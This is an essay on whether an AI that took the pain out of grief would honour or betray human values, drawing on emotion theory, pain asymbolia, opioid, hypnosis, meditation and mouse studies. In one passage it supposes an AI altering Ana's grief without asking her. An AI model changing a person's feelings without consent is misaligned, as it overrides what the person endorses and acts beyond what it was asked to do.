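# Would removing the unpleasantness of emotions honour or betray human values?

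## What would it mean to take the unpleasantness out of an emotion?

Fear, grief and guilt usually feel bad, but they are also useful. Fear gets people out of danger, and guilt leads them to apologise. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much this usefulness depends on the bad feeling. The prospect of very capable artificial intelligence makes the disagreement practical, because an AI might be able to stop an emotion from hurting while people went on behaving as before. That might give people what they care about or take it away from them.

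Suppose Ana's sister has died, and an AI can take the pain out of Ana's grief. Ana still weeps, remembers her sister, visits the grave on Sundays and carries out the wishes her sister left. A neighbour would notice nothing odd. No existing drug or device can remove the pain in this way. This invented case keeps Ana's conduct the same so that people can argue about the feeling alone.

Ana's case resembles some older ones. In the *Odyssey*, Helen drugs the wine to keep grief away from her guests, among them Telemachus, who fears that his father is dead. An essay from the Oxford Uehiro Centre supposes that Helen wants to remove only the unpleasant feeling, so that Telemachus can still think fondly of his father. In *The New Yorker*, Louis Menand asked whether you would take a pill that relieved the sleeplessness, weeping and lost appetite of bereavement but left your love and your memories alone.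 A reader later put his question to the philosophers at AskPhilosophers. Menand asks readers to assume that grief lifts by itself after six months, so the pill would only end it sooner. His pill stops the weeping, whereas Ana's AI leaves the weeping and stops the hurt, which makes sense only if the hurt is a separate part of grief.

### The parts of an emotion

Researchers have no agreed definition of emotion, but they mostly agree on what a typical one contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She evaluates the bear as dangerous, her heart rate and blood pressure rise, her jaw drops, her attention fixes on the bear, she is motivated to flee, and she has an unpleasant feeling. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives much the same list for someone who opens the fridge and finds spoiled food. Theorists disagree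 about which of these parts are essential to an emotion, which they call the problem of parts. Some say it is the feeling, others the evaluation or the motivation.

Ana's grief has all of these. Its appraisal is that she has lost someone she cannot replace. Its bodily arousal is the tight chest and the bad nights, its expression is the weeping, and its impulses are to go to the grave or dial her sister's number. It also hurts, and that hurt is its *valence*, which is how good or bad an experience feels. Barlassina defines the word this way in *Valence*, but other writers use it more loosely. Colombetti (2005), in *Appraising valence*, found that it sometimes refers to a whole emotion and sometimes to one aspect of it. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* reports that theorists read it either as pleasantness or as the tendency to approach or avoid. Those two readings conflict in Ana's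 case, because grief draws her towards photographs that hurt her. This section is concerned only with how good or bad an emotion feels. *What Makes Emotions Positive or Negative?* argues that the notion of valence hampers science because sorting emotions into positive and negative predicts their effects poorly, but Ana's grief still hurts even if that is true.

Valence also differs from arousal, which is the body's activation, and from intensity, which is the overall strength of the emotion. *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* points out that an intense emotion can come with high or low arousal. Ana's grief as she lies still at three in the morning may combine low arousal with great intensity and very negative valence. A sedative that halved the intensity of her grief would probably also dull her memories and her wish to visit the grave. The AI makes a narrower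 change, a *decoupling*, which alters the valence and keeps the other parts.

There is some reason to think that the parts are separate enough for this. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, reviews the science and argues that the appraisal comes first and causes the arousal, the impulses to act and the valence. On his account, the impulse to run from the bear and the unpleasant feeling both come from the appraisal, and neither causes the other. Ana could therefore still cry and reach for the telephone if only the valence changed.

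Her later conduct might change, however, because Carruthers also thinks that valence guides choice, learning and attention. When people plan, they imagine the options, respond to each with some good or bad feeling, and generally pick the one that feels best. When an outcome feels better or worse than they expected, they adjust the value they attach to outcomes of that sort. So without the hurt, Ana might weep on the day of the funeral and yet, a year later, imagine a Sunday without the visit, feel no pang at the thought, and stay in bed. The stipulation that she behaves as before is therefore a strong one, and something else may have to serve the functions that the hurt served.

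### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Pearce (1995) proposed abolishing unpleasant feeling by technical means in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto for replacing suffering, including grief and other mental pain, with a motivational system that runs on "gradients of bliss". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, took up the proposal in his 2009 essay *Serious Stories* (Read the Sequences) and asked whether people would want such a world. The AI side of the question comes from *value learning*, the idea that an AI should infer what people care about from their choices, words or reactions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that this research rarely defines values, so it is unclear whether an AI that had learned everything Ana does for her sister would have learned what Ana cares about.

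These writings describe several different changes to a feeling, sometimes within a page of each other, and an argument about one change often doesn't hold for another.

*Removal* takes the unpleasantness away and leaves the emotion feeling neutral. Ana's weeping would be like sneezing, something her body does. She would know that her sister is gone and that the loss is great, but knowing this would not hurt. Helen's drug, as the Uehiro essay imagines it, works this way. One drawback is that if every bad feeling becomes neutral, a terrible loss feels no worse than a small one, and Ana can no longer tell from the feeling which matters more.

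*Shift* avoids that problem by moving all feelings up the scale and keeping the differences between them. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of the Far Out Initiative, a group inspired by Pearce, explains his view with numbers. Suppose ordinary feelings run from −50 (tortured despair) to +50 (ecstasy). Pearce would raise the whole range by 100, to between +50 and +150, and he thinks life in the new range would be just as meaningful. If Ana's grief is at −40 and a quiet afternoon is at +5, the shift moves them to +60 and +105. The 45-point gap remains, so grief is still much worse than the afternoon, but it now feels better than the best moment of her old life. In his current abstract, on the BLTC Research site, Pearce writes of "information-sensitive" gradients and aims for a world where no experience falls below zero.

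A shift would change nothing for an ideal decision-maker. Such an agent gives each outcome *x* a utility *u(x)* and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities. Adding a constant *c* to the utility of every outcome raises the expected utility of every option by exactly *c*, because the probabilities sum to one. The agent therefore ranks the options as before and makes the same choices. Yudkowsky calls the result "literally the same utility function", but adds that people are not built like this, since the brain has distinct circuits for positive and negative feedback. Carruthers likewise holds that good and bad valence do not lie on one dimension with a midpoint, although people can weigh one against the other. Moving Ana from −40 to +60 might therefore mean shutting down one system and starting another, and the arithmetic does not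 guarantee that she would act as before.

*Replacement* swaps the unpleasantness for an urge or signal that does the same job without hurting. Yudkowsky guesses that one could replace pain with an urge not to do certain things, without pain's "intolerable subjective quality". On Sunday morning Ana would feel a pull towards the cemetery, rather like the pull to finish a crossword, and it would be strong enough to get her there. Pearce also writes of replacing the pathways of pain, but his plan is mostly a shift, because his gradients keep a scale of better and worse feelings.

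*Indifference* changes the person's attitude to the feeling but not the feeling itself. Ana's grief would still be at −40, and she could describe the ache accurately, but she would do nothing to be rid of it. The closest medical parallel may be pain asymbolia, a rare condition after brain damage in which patients seem to recognise pain but are not bothered by it. An observer could not easily tell an indifferent Ana from one whose grief had become neutral.

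Real people are hard to classify this way. Astral Codex Ten describes Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no pain and has never been anxious or depressed, though she cries at sad films. When her first husband killed himself, she was back at work the day after the funeral. Her feelings may lack unpleasantness, or they may be unpleasant without her minding. But she also recalls thinking of his death, "Maybe it's good", given the state he had been in. That is an unusual appraisal, which makes her different from Ana, whose appraisal and conduct don't change.

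Each of these changes can also be partial. Yudkowsky leans towards removing only the pain that "grinds down and destroys a mind" and keeping the pain of, say, losing a lover. Under that rule, Ana would still hurt, within limits.

### Four things that people might care about

Whether any of this would be good for Ana depends on what we mean by "the things she cares about". Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that an AI might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) repeats the point that "human values" names no single target, and separates choosing a target from finding out what people in fact want. Four senses of "the things she cares about" matter most in Ana's case.

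*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes experienced utility, which is how life feels, from decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. The two diverge even without AI. The paper describes systematic errors in how people remember past episodes, which can lead them to prefer the worse of two options.

A third sense is what people endorse, meaning the desires and feelings they approve of in themselves on informed reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* shows how this differs from choice, using the example of an orphan raised in a monastery. When he is offered work outside as a cook or gardener, he chooses to stay a monk. He has no conception of any other life, so nobody knows what he would want if he understood the alternatives.

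The last sense is what is good for people, whatever they think. The same encyclopedia describes a brilliant mathematician who, fully informed about her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her. Others, who believe in an objective list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, think she is wasting her life. Hedonists hold that a good life is one with a balance of pleasure over pain, so for them how life feels and what is good for a person are the same thing. The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked while they lay plugged into it. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not merely seem to do them.

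In Ana's case, the four can conflict. Suppose the AI removes the unpleasantness of her grief without asking. Her life feels better and her choices are the same, but if asked, she might have said that she would be ashamed not to hurt for her sister. The AI would then have gone against what she endorses. Suppose instead that she is worn out by the third week and begs for the change, then thinks it over a year later and wishes she hadn't. The AI followed her choice but went against her reflective judgement. If it had refused because it thought grieving was good for her, it would have overridden her choice and left her in pain for the sake of a good that she may not recognise.

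Indifference gives the oddest result, because Ana no longer wants the ache to stop, so none of her wishes goes unmet, yet her life feels exactly as bad as it did. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns of a milder gap between preferences and well-being in existing AI systems, which developers train on people's preferences even though the two frequently diverge.

It also matters when we ask Ana. She may warmly approve of the change afterward, but the change itself may have caused her approval. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences, we cannot tell whether it respects people or shapes what they come to want. Gabriel raises a related worry about people who have had little and learned to want little.

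### Two answers

One answer is that the AI honours Ana's values. She still cares about her sister, and she keeps the memories, the visits and the promises. She loses only the hurt, which was a burden that came with grief. Pearce argues that sadness and anxiety are often good for our genes but bad for us, and on that view she has no more reason to keep the hurt than a toothache. This answer holds only if the unpleasantness can be separated from the rest of grief and nothing Ana values depends on it.

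The other answer is that the AI betrays her values. Part of loving someone is being open to the hurt of losing them. If Ana tends the grave without pain, she has lost some of what tied her to her sister, even if neither she nor the neighbour can identify anything missing. This answer is right only if the hurt is part of caring about the dead, and not just something that has always accompanied it.

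## Can pain be felt without being unpleasant?

Bodily pain is a useful test of whether a feeling can lose its unpleasantness, because neurologists have examined patients in whom this seems to have happened. People with pain asymbolia notice a pinprick or a flame and often say that it hurts, but they do not mind. If this description is right, a feeling can still be recognisable without being unpleasant, and the first answer about Ana depends on that. Philosophers disagree about whether the description is right, and the medical records are few and mostly old.

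### The patients

Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel, two physicians in Vienna, described the first case in 1928. In *Die Schmerzasymbolie*, Jahn and Steinberg (2020) retell it from the original papers. Anna H. was 73 and still working as a saleswoman when she had what looked like a stroke. It left her with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, and apraxia, difficulty carrying out purposeful movements. Her doctors pricked, struck and pinched her arms, legs, belly, face and tongue. They held a flame to her finger, whistled shrilly beside her ear and burned magnesium wire in front of her eyes.

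She noticed all of it. At most she twitched or drew the limb back a little. Often she laughed, or rubbed the spot as if it itched. She lifted her skirt to offer a thigh they had already pricked. Once she thanked them and said, "that was very good, that hurt me so much". She stayed friendly when they came at her with a knife and a hammer, and she looked curious as she injured herself with a needle and tweezers.

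Schilder concluded that the fault lay in the higher stages of perception, not in the sensory input. He did not think that she was numb, because she plainly registered the stimuli and a stroke on one side of the brain would not numb the whole body. He did not blame inattention either, since she sometimes turned towards the needle. By 1930 he had eleven cases from Vienna and New York and thought the condition common. Neurology textbooks now barely mention it. Jahn and Steinberg wonder whether Schilder, excited by Anna H., saw in later patients what he wanted to see, though they also suspect that doctors who have never heard of asymbolia overlook it.

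The most careful examination came sixty years later in *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), which described six patients, five with strokes and one with bleeding after an injury. Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, consider its diagnostic criteria the strictest in the literature. Patients had to be alert and cooperative, with no dementia, confusion, psychiatric history or deficit in perceiving pain, and had to show little or no movement or emotion in response to painful stimuli anywhere on the body.

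The examiners applied heat and heavy pressure, bent joints too far, squeezed calf muscles and Achilles tendons, and pinched and pricked the skin. They also threatened the patients with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. The patients flinched far less than normal or not at all. None complained or became angry, and some laughed. Five of the six also ignored spoken threats. The patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves, and *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) notes that this sometimes led to serious injury outside the laboratory. The damage was on the left side of the brain in four patients and on the right in two, but in all six it included the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain.

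People with the same diagnosis apparently differ in whether their bodies react to painful stimuli. In the 1988 patients, such stimuli raised the heart rate and caused sweating, as they normally do. Anna H.'s doctors had looked for changes in her pulse and pupils and found none.

### What three patients can show

Berthier and his colleagues also gave three of the six patients electric shocks of rising strength. Each patient said when the shock first became painful (the threshold) and when it became intolerable (the tolerance). Endurance was the difference between the two. Griffith and Kind report an average threshold of 5.1 milliamperes for the three patients and 3.9 for five controls, which was not a statistically significant difference. The patients' endurance was more than 600% greater than the controls'. The natural interpretation is that the patients recognised pain at about the normal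 shock strength but didn't mind it.

With samples this small, finding "no significant difference" is very little evidence that the thresholds were the same. The patients' average was about 30% higher, and the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size. If we rank all eight people by threshold, there are 56 ways to place the three patients among the eight ranks. If every patient ranked above every control, the most lopsided result possible, a standard two-sided rank test would give a probability of 2 in 56, or 3.6%, just inside the usual 5% limit. If only one control outranked one patient, the probability would be 4 in 56, or 7.1%, and the result would not be significant.

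The gap in endurance is much larger and harder to explain by chance, but it has several possible causes. The shocks may not have been unpleasant, or they may have been unpleasant without the patients minding, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The patients also may not have fully understood what "intolerable" meant. Even the threshold is ambiguous, because someone could call a shock "painful" at the right moment just by knowing how strong a shock has to be before people call it that.

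### Missing hurt or missing care

Philosophers took up asymbolia largely because of Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*. Grahek held that one component of ordinary pain registers the location and strength of the stimulus, and another makes the experience unpleasant and moves the person to act. *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) explains that, in his view, damage to the back of the insula stops the emotional signal from joining the sensory one, leaving the patient with pain without painfulness. But Grahek wrote that the bare sensation that remains "comes to nothing and serves no biological purpose".

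Bain's main objection is that the absence of unpleasantness explains too little. If a pinprick isn't unpleasant, we can see why the patient doesn't grimace or pull away. But Stengel had a patient who recognised the horn of a lorry bearing down on him, failed to react, and was almost run over. Other patients did nothing when told that they were about to be hurt. People who are born unable to feel pain still try to avoid injury, so the loss of unpleasant pain cannot fully explain why these patients failed to react to danger.

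In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Colin Klein (2015) argues that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, which would explain the case of the lorry. On his theory, a pain is a command from the body, such as "keep weight off that ankle", and it comes with a priority. He thinks the patients' pain is unchanged, so they still receive the command, but they respond like someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop!" and doesn't realise that the shout is meant for him.

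Bain illustrates the two views with a burglary. On Grahek's view, the security system detects the intruder but the alarm doesn't sound, whereas on Klein's, the alarm sounds but nobody comes. Bain thinks Klein has the opposite problem to Grahek's, because Klein can explain why patients don't react to the lorry but not why they don't react to the pinprick. If I stopped caring what happened to my hand, an agonising pain in it would presumably still be agonising, and I would still want it to stop. Klein's view also leaves it unclear why patients who felt an unpleasant pain would deny that it was unpleasant, or why they wouldn't wince.

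Klein may not be committed to all this. Griffith and Kind say he treats suffering as a second reaction, directed at the body's command, so a person could have the pain without the suffering. Asymbolia is a case of indifference on Bain's reading of Klein, but may be closer to removal on Griffith and Kind's.

Bain combines the two theories. He thinks that an unpleasant pain represents part of one's body as damaged and also represents that damage as bad, and that the second element makes the pain unpleasant. Damage to the body strikes a person as bad only if they care about their body, just as someone watching a rock fall towards a vase fears for the vase only if they care about it. The asymbolic patient doesn't care about their body, so their pain lacks its evaluative part and isn't unpleasant. This lack of care explains their reaction to the lorry, and the resulting lack of unpleasantness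 explains their reaction to the pinprick.

One difficulty for this theory is that an asymbolic patient of Schilder and Stengel's still got thirsty and drank. If thirst is unpleasant in the same way as pain, its unpleasantness should depend on the same care for the body. Bain suggests that caring that the body is undamaged may be distinct from caring that its needs are met, and that the brain damage destroys only the first. This may be right, but he introduces the distinction to defend the theory against this case, and nobody has tested it. He also says his conclusions are conditional, because asymbolia is less well documented than one would like.

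Philip Gerrans explains asymbolia in terms of *depersonalisation*, a state in which people feel detached from their own experiences or bodies. In *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* (Gerrans, 2020), he argues that asymbolic patients feel pain in their bodies without feeling that it is theirs. He first traced this to low activity at the front of the insula, which he thinks turns bodily signals into emotional ones. But the damage in asymbolia is usually at the back of the insula, where the brain brings together basic information about the state of the body. Gerrans therefore revised his account in *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024). He now proposes that the brain fails to assign signals of bodily damage to the bodily self, so they never get an emotional evaluation.

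Some depersonalised patients do talk in this way. Klein and Duval quote one whom the French psychologist Pierre Janet recorded describing "a pain that did not reach the soul". The patient did not know whether he was suffering. The recorded remarks of asymbolic patients are different. One said, in a 1937 report, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me; that is nothing". This patient reports not minding the pain, but doesn't suggest that it felt like someone else's. Gerrans's evidence for the feeling of disownment comes mainly from people with depersonalisation, so his theory depends on the two conditions being closely related.

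Klein and Bain point instead to how often indifference to pain and indifference to threats occur together. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a stroke can remove two separate abilities by damaging neighbouring parts of the brain. Bain also reports an exception: one of the 1988 patients did react to visual threats. A few well-documented patients who ignored pinpricks but jumped out of the way of lorries would be strong evidence for Grahek's view.

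### Is it pain at all?

Griffith and Kind reject these theories' shared assumption that the patients are in pain. They argue first that it is hard to know what the patients meant by "hurt", because most had aphasia or word deafness, an inability to understand speech. An examiner who pricked Anna H.'s left hand asked whether it hurt, which is a leading question. She answered, "Well it hurts, but I don't know what that really is." Then she touched her chest and suggested that it might be her heart. Of the ten patients Schilder and Stengel described in 1931, five recovered from asymbolia as they recovered from their aphasia, and two said they could remember someone inflicting the pain but had not felt it. In a 1948 report by Jack Rubins and Emanuel Friedman, two patients insisted that a pin did not hurt even when it drew blood.

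Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is probably a symptom with several causes. They compare it to muteness, which can result from losing language or losing the larynx, so that two mute people may have nothing else in common.

Some of this has a good answer. Neuropsychologists expect a stroke that damages one ability to damage others that depend on nearby parts of the brain, so the aphasia doesn't show that the indifference to pain is a problem with words. They give more weight to *dissociations*, cases in which one ability fails while a related one survives. On a strict version of their method, a single well-documented case is enough to show that the two abilities are separate. The best evidence is a *double dissociation*, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern. Grahek thought he had one, because a patient described in 1999 could report an unpleasant feeling without being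 able to say where it was. Many readers think this was just pain the patient could not locate.

Mixed testimony is also less damaging than it seems. People whose pain has changed so much may well struggle to describe it, and the patients who always denied being in pain may have been insensitive to pain rather than asymbolic. Bain counts people as asymbolic only if they say that they feel pain. This definition is reasonable, but if doctors use reports of pain to pick out the patients, it is no discovery that all the patients report pain. The evidence then depends on how many patients with reliable language remain, and there seem to be very few. Griffith and Kind's example of asymbolia with little or no aphasia is the 1948 report, which includes the two patients who said that the pin didn't hurt.

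Griffith and Kind's second argument is about parts and wholes. They say that Grahek needs three claims that cannot all be true:

- Pain is complex, with both a sensory and an emotional component.
- What asymbolic patients feel is not complex, because it has only the sensory component.
- What asymbolic patients feel is pain.

The sensory part of pain is not itself a pain, just as a car's engine is not itself a car. If Grahek replies that the sensory part is enough to make something a pain, he gives up the claim that pain is complex.

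This argument works against anyone who thinks every pain must share a set of features. Many natural kinds have no such set. Nearly all humans have kidneys, but someone who has lost both and lives on dialysis is still human. Members of a species resemble one another because mechanisms such as interbreeding keep their features together, but no single feature is required. Pain may be the same kind of category. Evolution, genes and development keep the sensation and the unpleasantness together in almost everyone, but a stroke could separate them and what is left would still be pain. Griffith and Kind accept that their argument about parts has no force against people who reject fixed essences.

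There is also a larger but less tidy body of evidence. By some estimates, as many as 70% of people have at least one episode of depersonalisation, and people on morphine sometimes say that they still feel their pain but it no longer bothers them. Klein and Duval trace the argument over whether to include such cases back to the nineteenth century. German neurologists looked for specific deficits caused by damage in specific places, and Grahek follows them. French psychiatrists described clusters of many symptoms, including indifference to pain, and Klein's view is closer to theirs. Schilder belonged to the German school but later wrote that one could speak of an "asymbolia for danger".

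Whether we call this pain matters less for Ana than for the philosophy of pain. Griffith and Kind themselves accept that the patients can tell a sharp stimulus from a dull one, can tell roughly when it would be painful to others, and do not suffer. It is still unclear how much of the feeling is left. The patients may have a sensation that they recognise from earlier pains, without the hurt, or they may have lost the pain altogether and merely detect that a prick is strong.

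### Roger

The 1988 paper proposed that pain loses its unpleasantness when damage to the insula disconnects the areas that register a stimulus from the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion. Brain imaging seemed to support this, since the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain, become active when people are in pain. If these regions produce the unpleasantness, someone who has lost them should not find pain unpleasant.

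In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015), Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues tested this on a man they call Roger. When he was 28, a viral brain infection destroyed about 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala, another limbic structure, on both sides. At 55 he had severe amnesia, but his intelligence, language and attention were normal, which makes his reports of his own pain more reliable than those of most of the asymbolic patients.

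On four days the researchers put one of his hands into water at 0 °C, behind a curtain and without telling him whether the water would be warm or cold. He rated how intense the pain was in two sessions and how unpleasant it was in the other two. To explain the difference, they told him that a radio can be loud without being disagreeable. His ratings reached the top of the scale in three sessions and 8.7 out of 10 in the fourth. He kept his hand in the water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He grimaced, his heart rate rose, and he shouted "I want it out!" In warm water he showed no sign of pain and made jokes.

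So the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala are not necessary for pain to be unpleasant. If anything, Roger suffered more than other people, and Feinstein and colleagues suggest that these regions may help keep pain under control. *Roles of the insular cortex in the modulation of pain*, a study of people with damage to the insula, concludes that the brain can produce the experience of pain without the insula. Damage to the back of the insula and the neighbouring cortex can cause severe chronic pain, and one patient killed himself to escape it. Feinstein and colleagues also report that nobody had replicated the 1988 finding.

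The 1988 patients may still have been described correctly, despite Roger's case. Their doctors examined them soon after their strokes, whereas Roger had had 27 years to recover, and other parts of his brain may have taken over the work. Feinstein and colleagues think this is likely, and point out that a region isn't necessary if others can take over its work. It could still be the region that normally does that work. A sudden injury on one side might also disrupt a system that would have adapted to a complete loss.

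Gerrans suggests instead that Roger kept the behaviour and bodily reactions that go with pain but not the emotion. He points out that Roger cannot learn to fear a painful stimulus, although he reacts to it each time. But Roger understood the radio comparison and called the cold water "extremely unpleasant", which is hard to reconcile with Gerrans's explanation. Roger also has no amygdala and very little memory, and either might explain why he doesn't learn.

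### What this means for Ana

Patients with pain asymbolia are a poor model of Ana, because her AI leaves her behaviour as it was, while the patients' behaviour changed a great deal. They didn't pull away from flames or learn from their injuries, and some hurt themselves on purpose. If they had lost only the unpleasantness of pain, their behaviour would be evidence that protective action depends on that unpleasantness. If they had also lost their care for their bodies, we can't tell which loss caused the harm.

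The opposite pattern, pain behaviour without felt pain, looks more like Ana from the outside. *Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with epilepsy who behaved during seizures as if in pain but reported feeling none. But seizures caused their behaviour, whereas Ana has to keep visiting a grave for reasons of her own.

The dispute between the philosophers bears more directly on Ana's case. If Grahek is right, unpleasantness is a detachable part of pain, and it is reasonable to ask whether grief has a similar part. If Klein or Bain is right, the patients stopped minding their injuries because they had stopped caring about their bodies. Ana would similarly stop hurting because her sister no longer mattered to her, which would not honour her values.

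An AI might be able to stop the hurt without affecting Ana's love for her sister. Bain claims that pain can be unpleasant only if the person cares, but caring may not be enough to make it unpleasant, so the AI might block the hurt at some later point. Even then, if Bain's account of pain also holds for grief, more than Ana's comfort would change. On that account, the hurt is how the loss strikes her as bad. Without it, she could still believe and sincerely say that her sister's death was terrible, but it would no longer feel terrible to her.

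## Does protective behaviour survive when pain stops hurting?

A stroke that takes the unpleasantness out of pain usually does other damage, so we can conclude little from asymbolia. Opioids, surgery, hypnosis and meditation can also make pain less unpleasant, and researchers can study most of them under better conditions. For each, we need to know whether people still feel the stimulus, how unpleasant they find it, and whether they still protect themselves. Human studies have mostly measured sensation and unpleasantness, while animal studies have measured behaviour, so the evidence rarely covers all three at once.

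### Opioids and surgery

Some patients on morphine report that they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them. If that were morphine's only effect, hospitals would already stock a drug that decouples pain from its unpleasantness. Richard Gracely, Patricia McGrath and Ronald Dubner (1979) found the reverse with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. When they stimulated the nerves of people's teeth and had them rate the pain's intensity and unpleasantness separately, fentanyl lowered the intensity but not the unpleasantness.

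Wang, Huang and colleagues (2009), in *Morphine modulation of pain processing in medial and lateral pain pathways*, recorded from single neurons in four brain areas of awake rats. Two areas are in the pathway that carries the location and strength of a stimulus, and two are in a pathway that researchers associate with emotion. Morphine weakened the response to painful heat in all four. A patient on morphine whose pain has stopped bothering them may therefore just have less pain.

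We also can't learn much about protective behaviour from these patients, because most of them are in bed, the drug makes them drowsy, and a plaster cast or a nurse protects the injury for them.

Patients have given similar reports after cingulotomy, an operation that destroys a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides of the brain. Surgeons use it for pain or psychiatric illness only when nothing else has helped. In 1962 the neurosurgeons Eldon Foltz and Lowell White described patients who said after the operation that they still had their pain but it distressed them much less. Ronald Cohen and colleagues (1999) tested people who had undergone cingulotomy for chronic pain and found that they did less on their own initiative, while most of their other abilities had changed little. Losing initiative would matter for Ana, because she goes to the cemetery without anyone telling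 her to.

The loss of initiative may be a separate effect of the surgery, since the anterior cingulate does more than process pain. Roger, who had lost almost all of his anterior cingulate, still found iced water extremely unpleasant. Chronic pain is also a poor test of protective behaviour because it usually doesn't signal a new danger, so a patient can stop minding it without extra risk. How these patients would respond to a fresh burn is a separate question that the operation was not designed to test.

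### Hypnosis and meditation

Pierre Rainville and colleagues (1997) came closer to changing only the unpleasantness of pain. They hypnotised volunteers, put each volunteer's hand in painfully hot water, and suggested that the pain would feel more or less unpleasant. The ratings of unpleasantness followed the suggestions, while the ratings of intensity stayed about the same. In brain scans, activity in the anterior cingulate changed with the unpleasantness, but activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which registers sensations from the body, did not. When the group later suggested that the pain would be more or less intense, both ratings rose or fell together. It seems that people can find the same sensation less unpleasant, but that a weaker sensation is generally less unpleasant too.

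People who have just been told that a pain will bother them less may report that it does just to be obliging. The scans make this less likely but can't rule it out. A larger limitation for our question is that the volunteers had agreed to leave their hands in the water, so they had no occasion to protect themselves.

Experienced meditators show the same pattern without hypnosis. *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief* summarises a 2013 experiment in which Lutz and colleagues applied heat of up to 49 °C to the left wrists of 14 long-term practitioners and 14 novices. The practitioners found the heat as intense as the novices did, but less unpleasant. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* reports that Zorn and colleagues found much the same in 27 Tibetan Buddhist meditators, although a tendency to catastrophise less was also associated with lower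 intensity when the heat was brief. The 27 meditators had practised for an average of 41,357 hours, equivalent to ten hours a day for more than eleven years. People who practise that much may have been unusual to begin with, and their training teaches them to describe experience in these terms.

Trials that randomly assign beginners to meditation avoid self-selection, but their results are less selective for unpleasantness. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief* describes one by Zeidan and colleagues with unusually good controls. Some participants had four 20-minute sessions of mindfulness training. Others had sham training that copied everything except the mindfulness instructions, used a cream they wrongly believed to be a painkiller, or listened to a book. Real training reduced pain intensity by 27% and unpleasantness by 44%, while sham training reduced them by 9% and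 24%. The advantage of real over sham training was therefore nearly the same for intensity (18 percentage points) as for unpleasantness (20 points).

Newer work on intensity also gives little support to the idea that meditation acts on unpleasantness alone. *The Effects of Mindfulness‐Based Programs on Pain‐Related Cognitions*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, covers people with chronic muscle and joint pain. In 15 studies with 1,090 participants, pain was less *intense* after a mindfulness programme than after no treatment, by 0.8 standard deviations, or about 0.5 without the two most extreme studies. The certainty of this evidence is low, and some of the difference may be a placebo effect, since the comparison group had no treatment. In *Waiting for pain*, a trial from January 2026, a ten-minute recording did not reduce the intensity of pain from a medical procedure. If meditation can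 cleanly separate intensity from unpleasantness, it seems to do so only in experts.

Nobody seems to have checked whether those experts burn themselves more often in the kitchen. They evidently manage their lives, but they still find pain somewhat unpleasant, and that may be enough to protect them. We can't infer from their case what would happen if the unpleasantness fell to zero.

### Mice that seem not to mind

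Researchers can go further with animals by switching off chosen brain cells and watching what the animal does. They usually sort a mouse's reactions to pain into two kinds. Some are reflexes, such as jerking a paw away, which the spinal cord can produce without the brain. Others, such as tending the paw, trying to escape and learning to avoid the place where the pain occurred, depend on the brain. They call these "affective-motivational" because they take them as signs that the animal finds the pain unpleasant.

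In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (2019), Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues searched one part of the amygdala for the cells behind the second kind of reaction. They fixed a miniature microscope to each mouse's head and watched the neurons while they pricked a hind paw or wetted it with very hot or cold water. About 24% of the active neurons responded to painful stimuli, and the more strongly this group responded, the more vigorously the mouse reacted. They gave other mice a series of pinpricks and genetically marked the cells that became active, so that these cells produced an artificial receptor through which a drug could silence them.

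With these cells silent, the mice still detected a touch at the usual strength and still jerked the paw away, but they tended the paw less and made fewer attempts to escape. Their behaviour in a raised maze used to measure anxiety didn't change, and neither did their preference for sugar water, so the treatment had not made them generally fearless or listless.

The researchers also let the mice roam for an hour on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Six mice that had received only salt water soon learned to avoid both ends. Seven mice with silenced cells entered the ends more often and stayed longer. Corder and colleagues conclude that mice need these cells to choose and learn protective behaviour. Unlike the studies of people, this experiment shows the harm done by the change, because the mice still react to each painful contact but do not use it to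 avoid more pain.

Corder's laboratory has since tried to reproduce the effect of morphine in the anterior cingulate, as described in *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (Oswell and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026). Experimenters usually prod a mouse and record its reaction, which is a poor way to study pain that persists without prodding. The team instead filmed mice moving freely and used deep learning to recognise what each animal was doing from moment to moment. According to Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy 'switch' may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026), the system turned these natural behaviours into a measure of pain, which also helped the team judge how much treatment an animal needed.

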